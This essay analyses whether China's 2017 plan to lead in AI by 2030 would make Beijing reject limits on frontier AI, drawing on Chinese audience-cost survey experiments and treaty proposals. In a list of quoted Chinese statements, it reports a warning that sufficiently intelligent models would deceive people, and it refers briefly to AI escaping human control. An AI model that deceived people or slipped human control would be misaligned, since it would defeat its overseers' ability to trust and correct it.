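Beijing could have offered to slow down if the United States did the same and lifted its chip restrictions. Trump was so openly against a slowdown that there was little risk of his accepting, and the offer would have made China look responsible to the developing countries it is courting. Beijing made no such offer, which is some sign that it is not eager for a slowdown. But the offer would also have annoyed Trump just before a summit that both sides wanted to go well, and it might have implied that China's talk of human control was a promise to stop building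 something.

A real test would need a proposal from Washington that bound both countries. It might cap the computing power that companies in either country could use to train a model for one year, and let inspectors from both sides check the largest data centres. Beijing could accept, refuse, ask for chips in return or object to the inspectors, and each answer would reveal something different about its priorities. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party had just done well in the midterm elections, but Congress cannot negotiate with Beijing, and the president, who can, has so far shown no interest in making such an offer.

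## Experiments on whether Chinese leaders pay a price for backing down

Washington proposed no limit on frontier AI in 2026, so Xi Jinping never had to defend one at home. The closest evidence of how he might fare comes from experiments in which political scientists asked Chinese people to judge leaders who back down, usually in a dispute over islands. The experiments build on Fearon's idea that leaders lose domestic support when they go back on a public stand, which not everyone in the field accepts.

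### Who can punish an autocrat

Fearon expected democratic leaders to be punished more than autocrats for backing down. In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks replied that generals and politburo members can remove a leader, just as voters can. She thought an autocrat's threats would be as believable as a democratic leader's under three conditions. The people around him must be able to act together against him, they must think worse of him for bluffing than for conceding at the start, and foreigners must be able to see that he could be removed.

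Even when senior officials all want a leader gone, they have difficulty acting together, because anyone who moves alone may go to prison. Each waits until he is sure of the others. The Soviet officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB and majorities in the Party's leading bodies. Khrushchev did not fully control the KGB, so he did not hear of the plot in time.

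Weeks tested her argument on military disputes between states from 1946 to 1999. She reasoned that a government that believes a threat is less likely to respond with military action. After allowing for the two sides' power, their distance apart and the issue at stake, she estimated that targets responded militarily to about 27 per cent of challenges from democracies and about the same share from single-party states. The figure was 48 per cent for "personalist" regimes, where the leader controls the security services and personally appoints senior officials.

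China after Mao was mostly a single-party regime. But in 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and Xi has since removed many senior generals. Weeks treats repeated purges as a sign that a leader faces no real threat from his colleagues. If China has moved towards personalist rule, Xi would risk less by dropping a promise, and foreign governments would have less reason to believe that his promises bind him.

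Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubted that backing down hurts leaders much anywhere. They searched the crises since 1945 in which democracies had threatened authoritarian states, and studied several closely, including Suez in 1956 and the Cuban missile crisis. They found no case in which a public that had opposed a hard line punished its leader merely for failing to carry out a threat. In the few crises where broken threats did leaders some harm, the public had already wanted a tough policy. They concluded that people care more about the policy and national honour than about whether a leader's actions match his words.

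They also doubted the statistical studies, because the standard databases include many disputes in which nobody made a clear threat. Weeks took her measure of how targets respond from one of the scholars whose work they criticised for this. Their own cases have a different weakness as evidence about China, because they studied presidents and prime ministers who faced elections.

Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders avoid clear commitments. They leave the time, place and nature of their response vague, which gives them several ways to back out later. A leader can say that the other side's action was not the kind he had warned about, that concessions elsewhere made it unnecessary to act, that he has carried out the threat in a more limited form, or that circumstances have changed. Snyder and Borghard cite experiments with Americans in which backing down did a president much less political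 damage when he could point to new information.

The loose wording of the 2030 goal leaves similar ways out, and a leader who wanted to slow down could also cite new information, such as an accident nobody foresaw in 2017. Snyder and Borghard note that scholars of audience costs generally study threats leaders make during a crisis, not public commitments made long before one. A target set thirteen years ahead is well outside the theory's usual range.

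### What Chinese respondents disapprove of

Most researchers use the same kind of experiment. For example, they might tell 1,000 people that Japan has landed troops on a disputed island and that the Chinese government has done nothing, and tell another 1,000 that the government threatened to use force and then did nothing. They assign the stories at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If 50 per cent of the first group and 62 per cent of the second disapprove of the government's response, the empty threat has raised disapproval by 12 percentage points.

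Li and Chen (2018) ran survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults and found substantial disapproval of both empty threats and empty commitments. Respondents worried about damage to China's international reputation. Of all the experiments, these seem closest to the AI case, because a goal is more like a commitment than a threat. But governments that want limits on frontier AI would think better of China if it relaxed the 2030 goal, so Chinese citizens who care about the country's reputation might not object.

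*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on how the government's choice of words affects approval in China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical scenario, and in the other Weiss and Dafoe reminded respondents of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, as Li and Chen had also found. However, they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government doesn't carry out, so Chinese leaders can make such threats and do nothing without losing support.

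Respondents also thought better of restraint if the government told them that holding back now would bring success later, or reminded them of the injustices that foreigners had done to China. A leader could use the promise of later success to defend almost any retreat, including a pause in AI. But foreigners would hear that promise too, and American negotiators would be right to worry that the pause was temporary.

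Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested the widest range of reasons for backing down. In a 2015 survey, they presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which the leader chose not to escalate, and varied his reason. He promised economic sanctions instead of force, said that China is peaceful by nature, cited the harm a conflict would do to China's development, accepted United Nations mediation, or gave in to American military threats. The first four reasons raised approval above the baseline, while giving in to the threats reduced approval below it, especially among nationalists and hawks.

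Quek and Johnston cautiously concluded that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, Washington could constrain them further by trying to force them to back down. Their conclusion depends heavily on that condition, but they did show that the same decision to back down can be popular or unpopular depending on whether it looks like China's own choice.

### Protest as a message to foreigners

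Chinese leaders can also make backing down look politically damaging. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that an authoritarian government sends a signal to other countries when it allows or stops nationalist protests. Protests are dangerous for such a government because the crowd may turn on it and the police may find it hard to stop them. Allowing marches against Japan therefore signals to Tokyo that the government would find it difficult to make a concession, while preventing them signals that it wants room to compromise.

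*Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb 2026) extends this argument to online anger, which is less risky for the state than street protests. Chubb reconstructs the 2012 dispute over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea that China took over from the Philippines. He argues that a wave of online nationalism drew foreign attention to China's threats and helped deter Manila from resisting. Beijing was also visibly managing the outrage, which showed Manila that Beijing could calm the public if the Philippines gave way.

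Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often says popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, although the Party has extensive means of controlling opinion. Chinese negotiators could likewise tell the Americans that the public would never accept a cap on Chinese AI models while chip controls remain in force, and allow enough online anger to make the claim believable. There was little sign of this tactic in September 2026, when Xinhua reported less about the call for a slowdown in Chinese than in English.

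Ordinary people may not see nationalist protest as pressure on their own government. *Thank you for your surveillance*, a blog post by xianyangcb and a weaker source than the academic work, reports how 507 Chinese citizens interpreted two protests. About 43 per cent thought the main purpose of a protest against Japan's claim to disputed islands was to express emotion, and few thought the marchers wanted Beijing to change its policy. For a protest about an urban zoning change that hurt property owners, 89 per cent named the government or local authorities as the target, and 64 per cent said they would make concessions if they were the official responsible.

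The zoning protest may be the better comparison for a development goal. Few people will protest because China has slipped to second place in a ranking of language models. But firms and investors who lost money from a cap would, like the property owners, have a complaint about their own interests, whether or not the State Council had promised that China would lead the world in AI by 2030.

### Why approval may not bind policy

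All these respondents knew they were answering questions about an imaginary or recalled dispute. Researchers told them plainly that the government had threatened and then done nothing, which Chinese censors might hide or people might miss in the news. Snyder and Borghard make the same criticism of similar experiments elsewhere. Telling respondents this probably exaggerates how much backing down would hurt leaders, although a real crisis might also stir emotions that a questionnaire can't.

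The results also depend on who is sampled. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *China five surveys of the day* (2018) describes five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites, which found Chinese attitudes more hawkish than dovish overall. Internet users and elites were more hawkish still, so experiments that recruit online will tend to overstate how hawkish the public is. The result for elites is more troubling, because Weeks argues that elites are the ones who could remove a leader, and they rarely take part in these experiments.

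Fear may also distort the answers. If everyone hides the same amount of disapproval, the gap between an experiment's two groups does not change. But people may hide more when the government has plainly embarrassed itself, and the experiment will then understate how much they disapprove of backing down. Respondents who want their leaders to compromise may also hide that if they think the Party wants them to be tough. Researchers cannot easily tell how large either effect is.

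Public opinion also follows the Party. Morning Consult's *Chinese Appetites for Combative Foreign Policy Have Diminished, Mirroring the Party Line* reports that views softened as official language did, though 53 per cent of adults still wanted a more aggressive policy. The polling firm thought people had become less sure of their views rather than more dovish. But the doctoral dissertation *Harnessing the Masses* warns against exaggerating the state's influence, because citizens weigh the costs of a conflict and their support for hawkish policies can fade. Fading public support would give leaders a reason to back down.

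Actual crises suggest that leaders have more freedom to back down than the experiments imply. Tønnesson (2023) points out in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* that no Chinese foreign policy crisis has led to war since a clash with Vietnam in 1988, partly because China tends to de-escalate when it meets strong resistance. Quek and Johnston's respondents punished backing down only when it meant yielding to American threats. Either the Chinese public dislikes such retreats but can do little about them, or the government has been good at presenting them as something else.

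### From islands to AI

The price of an empty threat in these experiments depends on a clear promise and a visible failure, and the 2030 goal provides neither. The research on excuses carries over better, because any leader who accepts a limit will have to explain it. Quek and Johnston's five reasons have rough equivalents:

| Reason for backing down from Japan | Approval, against the baseline | Possible equivalent for an AI limit |
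|---|---|---|
| Using sanctions instead of force | Higher | Competing through wider use of AI instead of ever stronger models |
| China's peaceful identity | Higher | China as a responsible power that keeps AI under human control |
| Cost of conflict to development | Higher | Hard to use, since a limit might itself slow development |
| United Nations mediation | Higher | An agreement under the United Nations, which Beijing already prefers |
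| American military threats | Lower | A limit that China accepts under tariffs or chip controls |

The reason about development works against a limit on AI. A leader who avoids a war can say he is protecting growth, but one who caps AI is restricting something the Party has spent years describing as a source of growth. He would have to persuade people that an accident would do more harm than the limit. The other favourable reasons seem available, and Chinese diplomats were already using versions of two of them in 2026.

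Researchers have found that the Chinese public is similarly sensitive to American pressure in economic disputes. Tan's *Public Responses To Foreign Protectionism* describes three survey experiments in which American protectionism reduced Chinese citizens' support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation produced the same result. Some respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular. This evidence suggests that Washington's tightening of chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit would have reduced Chinese public support for cooperation on AI.

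Recent pollsters have asked about chips, tariffs and national strength more than about AI itself:

- In a survey from April to June 2025, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents did not see the United States as a friend, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*. They still wanted Beijing to mix cooperation with containment. They were confident about China's future but divided over which country was stronger now.
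- Between late October 2025 and early January 2026, pollsters surveyed 2,506 adults in mainland China. They concluded that the public was "ready to deal but not back down" on trade and wanted the United States to treat China as an equal, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026).
- The article *Public opinion in China is hardening on America and Taiwan*, which may describe the same poll, reports that 62 per cent backed retaliation in the trade war even at a cost to China. Only 4 per cent supported negotiating over chip export controls.

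The last figure may partly reflect the form of the question rather than a flat refusal to bargain over AI hardware. If respondents had to pick one policy from a list, the figure means that very few put negotiation first, and the other 96 per cent might have tolerated it. The wish for equality could raise support for a limit that bound both countries in the same way and lower support for one that kept China in second place.

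Chinese respondents are more willing to make concessions if they get something in return. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) found that a plurality supported negotiating over proposals for China to retreat from some of its claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States. In experiments for *The Problem of Sanctions Relief*, an unpublished manuscript on ending the trade war, Chinese respondents approved more of concessions to the United States if Washington lifted sanctions immediately in return. American respondents wanted to keep the sanctions until China had carried out its side of the deal. In a deal that exchanged limits on AI for access to chips, each government would therefore please its own public by asking the other to go first.

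## Whether the goal would make limits on frontier AI harder to accept

If Washington ever proposed a limit on frontier AI, Chinese officials could compare it with the sentence in the 2017 plan that sets the 2030 goal. That sentence calls for China's AI to be world-leading overall in theory, technology and application by 2030, and for China to be the primary, or a major, innovation centre. A limit might conflict with the aim of world-leading AI, the aim of being an innovation centre, or the 2030 date, but this depends heavily on which limit Washington proposes.

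| Limit | Words of the 2030 goal in conflict | Who in China would object most |
|---|---|---|
| A cap at today's frontier | "World-leading" theory and technology; "primary" centre | AI developers and research institutes |
| An equal slowdown for both countries | "By 2030" | AI developers and the ministries that support them |
| Testing before release, with incident reports | None | Companies with models to release; security agencies |
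| Bans on defined uses | None directly | The armed forces |
| A bargain that keeps China a step behind in return for access | "World-leading" and "primary" | The Party elite, nationalists and Chinese chip makers |

### A cap and a slowdown

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades. Governments would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. DeepSeek's R1 took about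 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the company could not legally repeat that run under the treaty.

The treaty would let people go on using existing AI. If American companies kept their stronger models, China could not become the primary centre in the sense of having the best models. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including some work on algorithms, which would make it harder for China to lead in AI theory.

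But the cap would also take away much of America's advantage in chips, because nobody could use extra chips for a larger training run. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own plan. The two countries would then compete mostly on how they used AI, which is where Beijing thinks it is strongest. An official who cared only about China's rank might therefore prefer this treaty to no treaty. Chinese developers would still object, since they would have to give up their next models.

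An equal slowdown sounds easier to accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not to stop training them. The last of the three steps he proposes is coordination with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a comment on the essay, describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

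Limiting both countries to the same rate of AI progress could keep China from catching up. Suppose American companies improve their best models by one point a month on some scale, and Chinese models are seven points behind, which corresponds to the seven-month lag that Epoch AI estimated. If Chinese companies began improving by 1.25 points a month in January 2027, they would catch up 28 months later, in the spring of 2029, in time for the 2030 goal. If the two governments instead agreed to cap improvement at half a point a month, the gap would stay at seven points for as long as the agreement lasted.

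A country that is behind would benefit more from a limit on frontier AI that rises slowly, because its companies could work at full speed until they reached it. American negotiators would presumably notice that such a limit would let China erase the US lead, which Amodei wants to keep.

Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert, put the objection more bluntly in a Global Times report, Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. He said that a company that is ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and that no company would really do so itself. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI have since partly answered this. They again urged caution in essays published on 30 November, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls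 From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that both said their companies had slowed internal development, and that Altman said this had brought a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, and nothing obliges the companies to continue the slowdown.

### Tests and bans

No phrase in the 2030 goal conflicts with testing models before release, and the plan itself promised to build the means for it.

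Some Chinese advisers already want part of this. Gong Ke runs the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, whose name echoes that of the 2017 plan. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, he called for mandatory incident reporting and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He also wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report, according to Free Press Journal. The two governments did not settle this when they announced their incident channel in September.

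Chinese laboratories can also do some of the testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

Test results would be harder to share. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote a detailed study of the plan in 2018, notes in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that information for monitoring safety is hard to separate from information that helps people build better AI. The two countries could agree on common tests and keep their results private, but each would then have to trust that the other had run them. Companies would dislike the delay from testing, and strict tests might hurt Chinese companies more because they release so many open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

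Bans on specific uses are even easier to reconcile with the goal. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone in China would publicly defend AI-assisted bioweapons. The plan's details for 2030 call for wide use of AI in national defence, so the armed forces could cite them against a ban on autonomous attacks. But under such a ban they could still use AI for logistics, war-gaming and intelligence, and the plan does not say that machines should decide whom to kill.

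Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in The Star's *Why US should adopt 'Chinese approach' in AI* (2025), saw military AI as possible common ground for the US and China. But he thought the tension between them made effective cooperation on governing AI "logically difficult". The vague Shenzhen understanding on human control a year later supports both views.

Some proposals fall between a ban on uses and a cap on development. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said at the Hong Kong forum that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for Trump and Xi to agree on a treaty that would bar every country from developing "unsafe AI". Neither proposal conflicts with the 2030 goal, because China could in principle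 lead the world in safe systems.

However, somebody has to decide which systems are dangerous before companies build them. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that the companies themselves may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. If he is right, a narrow rule like Gao's might work only if regulators stopped companies some distance short of the danger, and it would then start to resemble the cap that Gao opposes.

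### Staying a step behind

The goal would be hardest to reconcile with a deal that openly kept China a step behind, in return for which the United States might sell it better chips or give it access to American models. Under such a deal, China could perhaps still call itself "a major" centre, but its officials could not claim that its technology was on the way to leading the world.

No government seems to have offered this bargain explicitly. Amodei's call for a slowdown comes close, since he also wants to keep the American lead. His company, Anthropic, said in a policy paper that America's task was largely to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

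Xi told the Politburo in 2025 that China had to win an advantage in AI, so he could hardly present such a deal to it as a success. Nationalists would see the deal as submission, and the experiments on backing down under American threats suggest that a much larger public might agree. Huawei and other Chinese chip makers would lose customers to Nvidia just as the state was paying data centres to switch to Chinese chips.

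China is already a step behind in the most capable models, but it has never agreed to stay behind, and its companies are free to try to catch up. The bargain would oblige China to remain there in exchange for chips that Washington could stop selling at any time.

Many Americans would not want the exchange either. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that Washington should reject any deal that eased controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. It considered a grand bargain to end the competition neither realistic nor desirable, and recommended talks limited to the most extreme risks, which both sides now take seriously. The 2030 goal would not be an obstacle to those talks.

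### How the goal could get in the way

The local governments, universities and companies that followed the plan now have a stake in fast AI development. Many of their people would lose money or promotions under limits on frontier AI, and they can quote the 2030 goal as official policy when they complain.

*Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that China's local governments could resist limits on frontier AI. It criticises A Narrow Path, a treaty proposal by the campaign group ControlAI that would stop work on the most powerful models for twenty years, for underestimating these governments. A province whose leaders want growth and prestige may adopt an AI company as its "regional champion", as Anhui has supported the speech recognition company iFlytek. Its officials could then delay inspections, soften safety assessments or filter the information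 that reaches Beijing. After 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly under-reported air pollution and disabled monitors to protect their factories.

The post also says that the cheating ended when Beijing sent its own inspectors, who bypassed local officials. China has also accepted international inspections of its civil nuclear industry, which could be a model for AI. So local resistance is a good reason to doubt that China would fully carry out a cap, but a weaker reason to think that its leaders would refuse one. This resistance also doesn't depend much on the 2030 goal, since a governor who wants tax revenue will protect a successful company with or without a national plan to lead the world in AI.

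Gao Wen, an adviser on the 2017 plan who later lectured the Politburo, is a better example of someone with a stake in the goal itself. In Hong Kong in December 2026, he said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back AI over any single worry. When an American company calls for a slowdown, the leadership may well turn to people like him for advice. But Gao may have helped with the plan because he already believed in rapid development, in which case the plan didn't make him oppose a slowdown.

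The timing also makes a limit harder to accept. A two-year pause that began in 2028 would end just as the goal fell due. The next Party congress is due in the autumn of 2027, when Xi would least want rivals to be able to say he had accepted second place. The State Council also has to organise a midpoint evaluation of the current five-year plan before 2030, but that plan leaves out the 2030 goal. However, a pause that ended in 2029 would give a leader an excuse for missing the deadline, as the pandemic did when China failed to double its economy by 2020.

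The most serious problem is probably that a foreign demand can make a sensible compromise humiliating. The 2030 goal is better known in Washington than in most Chinese cities, so American politicians would probably boast of making Beijing give it up. Chinese commentators already describe the calls for a slowdown as a foreign demand. In September 2026 the state-owned China Daily compared the three American companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. A leader who had defended the 2030 goal as China's own would find it easier to accept limits he had helped to write.

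### Why leaders could work around it

There is no official measure of "world-leading", which makes it easy to declare success and would also make it easy to accept most limits. A leader who accepted a cap could say that China now led in applying AI and in making it safe. Foreign analysts might dismiss this claim, but they don't decide whether China has met its goals.

The double meaning of 主要 also makes limits easier to accept. If officials read it as "a major", a joint limit would show that China has met the goal. Only two countries can seriously limit frontier AI, and a treaty would name China as one of them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that runs the agreement. A Chinese diplomat could describe this as the recognition that the 2017 plan was meant to win.

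The plan can even be used as an argument for limits. In one sentence, in the translation by Creemers and colleagues, it directs officials to ensure that China leads in theory, that it occupies the "technological commanding heights", and that "applications are secure and controllable". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, which supports a treaty, collects encouraging Chinese statements. It dates China's willingness to engage on AI governance to "at least 2017" and cites the plan as evidence. Schmidt used the same plan in Washington as evidence that China meant to dominate.

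MIRI's other examples come from more senior people or from later years:

- Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".
- Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition" between countries over AI.
- Andrew Yao, one of China's most distinguished computer scientists, warned in 2025 of "existential risks" and said that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people.
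- Xi himself, in his Shanghai speech of July 2026, called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI.

MIRI wants a treaty and chose quotations that make one look possible. In these statements, Chinese officials usually call for rules, warnings and a role for the United Nations, but they don't say what China would stop building. Zhang came closest with his stop button, but he did not say who would press it or when. The quotations are better evidence that Chinese leaders can talk about losing control of AI without embarrassment than that they would accept a cap.

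In February 2026, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a commentator from People's Daily that it was "better to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible disaster. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published extracts in English, with a note that his views were not necessarily the newspaper's. Gao and Gong gave the opposite advice ten months later. Gong said that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests, evidently referring to American executives.

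Zeng's interview does not show that the leadership agrees with him. But the editors of two state newspapers evidently thought a slowdown could be mentioned despite the 2030 goal. In 2018, by contrast, the propaganda authorities ordered the media to stop using the name Made in China 2025.

### Other reasons to be reluctant

Chinese officials have many reasons to distrust limits on frontier AI that are unrelated to the 2030 goal. The one they give most often is that the United States wants to contain China. In an article published as Amodei's essay came out, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, complained that some countries restrict others' access to advanced technology in the name of national security. The Insider, a Russian news site that cites the Washington Post, reports that he called AI a new arena of rivalry between great powers. Li Yong, a trade researcher quoted by Qi, dismissed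 talk of runaway AI as a story that protects investors.

Suspicion of containment explains the timing and tone of Beijing's September reply better than the 2030 goal does, because Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls. It's less clear that Beijing would be as suspicious of a different offer. China Daily wrote in the same editorial that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". On the day Guo replied, telling Americans not to exaggerate the danger from AI, China's standards agency warned Chinese companies about recursive self-improvement in an updated safety framework and asked whether AI might develop beyond human control.

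China's position in the race gives it a more lasting reason for caution. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. The gap in chips is much wider. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic's policy paper cites an estimate that Huawei's chips would provide 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic wants to keep the chip controls, so it had a reason to choose a low figure, but few people think Huawei is close to Nvidia.

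Not all of these gaps are reasons to refuse limits. If Chinese companies expect the gap in computing power to grow, they should welcome a cap that makes computing power matter less. If they expect Huawei to catch up by the early 2030s, they would do better to wait. *Local detours on a narrow path* warns that China could sign a treaty while it needs foreign technology and leave once it doesn't. The paper predicts that this will be the biggest challenge for an ambitious treaty, but adds that the United States and its leading companies may be the larger obstacle at present.

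Economic need is the simplest explanation for Gao's remark that development is paramount, since officials are counting on AI to raise productivity in a weak economy. But hospitals and factories can use existing AI, and the proposal by Scher and colleagues would allow them to continue. Economic need is therefore a good argument against limiting the use of AI but a weaker one against limiting the training of ever larger models, unless the benefits Beijing expects depend on models that don't exist yet.

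Chinese researchers also doubt that anyone could check compliance with a limit. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis of an earlier appeal from Anthropic, points out that inspectors can count missile silos, while a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre. Better algorithms are even harder to detect, and thousands of start-ups and universities are working on AI. The analysis also notes that Anthropic made its appeal three days after filing to go public.

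The New Indian Express makes a similar point using the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because governments could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments can track chips, which are expensive, specialised, made by a few suppliers and needed in the thousands for a frontier model. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centres through supply records and electricity use, and inspectors would monitor how companies used their declared chips. This seems a good answer for today's largest training runs, but it will become less effective if companies learn to train powerful models with fewer chips. DeepSeek has already made some progress on this. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use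 its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance before anybody needs a treaty.

Foreign inspectors would also worry China's security agencies, which guard the country's data centres and would not want Americans inside them. American agencies would feel the same about Chinese inspectors. Both would probably object however China worded its development plan.

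### If the plan had never existed

The United States is the closest available comparison because it has not promised to lead the world in AI by a fixed date. Its government was still at least as hostile to limits as China's in 2026. Trump was hostile to them, and according to Qi, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. A government without such a goal can evidently refuse a slowdown simply because it wants to stay ahead of its rival.

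Without the 2017 plan, Xi would still have his 2018 speech about winning the initiative in global competition, his 2025 speech about gaining the advantage in AI, and his goal of making China a science and technology power by 2035. All three count against accepting permanent second place, so Beijing would almost certainly still have rejected a bargain that would keep China a step behind. It would probably still have accepted some testing and bans on defined uses, since its interest in avoiding accidents did not begin with the plan.

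The goal is most likely to matter when Beijing is nearly undecided about a cap or a slowdown. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader and a laggard each choose whether to race. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the value of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but having fewer chips does not.

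A simplified example shows how the 2030 goal could affect China's decision. Suppose American companies have paused, and Beijing thinks that pressing on would bring a 50 per cent chance of taking the lead, which it values at 10, and a 10 per cent chance that somebody loses control of an AI system. The expected gain is 5, which equals a 10 per cent chance of losing 50, so China gains more by racing if Beijing puts the harm from that disaster below 50. If keeping a public promise raises the value of the lead to 12, the threshold rises to 60. The goal therefore changes China's decision only if Beijing puts the harm between 50 and 60.

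The numbers are invented. The real value of keeping this promise is probably small, since China's leaders have rarely repeated it, and the harm from a disaster is likely to matter much more. A serious accident in a Chinese data centre would presumably raise Beijing's estimate of that harm by far more than the promise is worth.

The plan may have mattered more by making China a stronger competitor. If its money, university courses and local programmes helped to produce companies such as DeepSeek, China has more to lose from a cap, and the United States has more reason to want a cap that includes China. But a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, which may support Triolo and Webster's view that private companies would have succeeded without the plan.

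The plan also affected American opinion. Politicians who believe that China has pledged to overtake the United States are less likely to propose a limit to Beijing. Before the two governments' September dialogue, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, urged them to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, but warned against expecting a treaty. Neither government has reported any such discussion.
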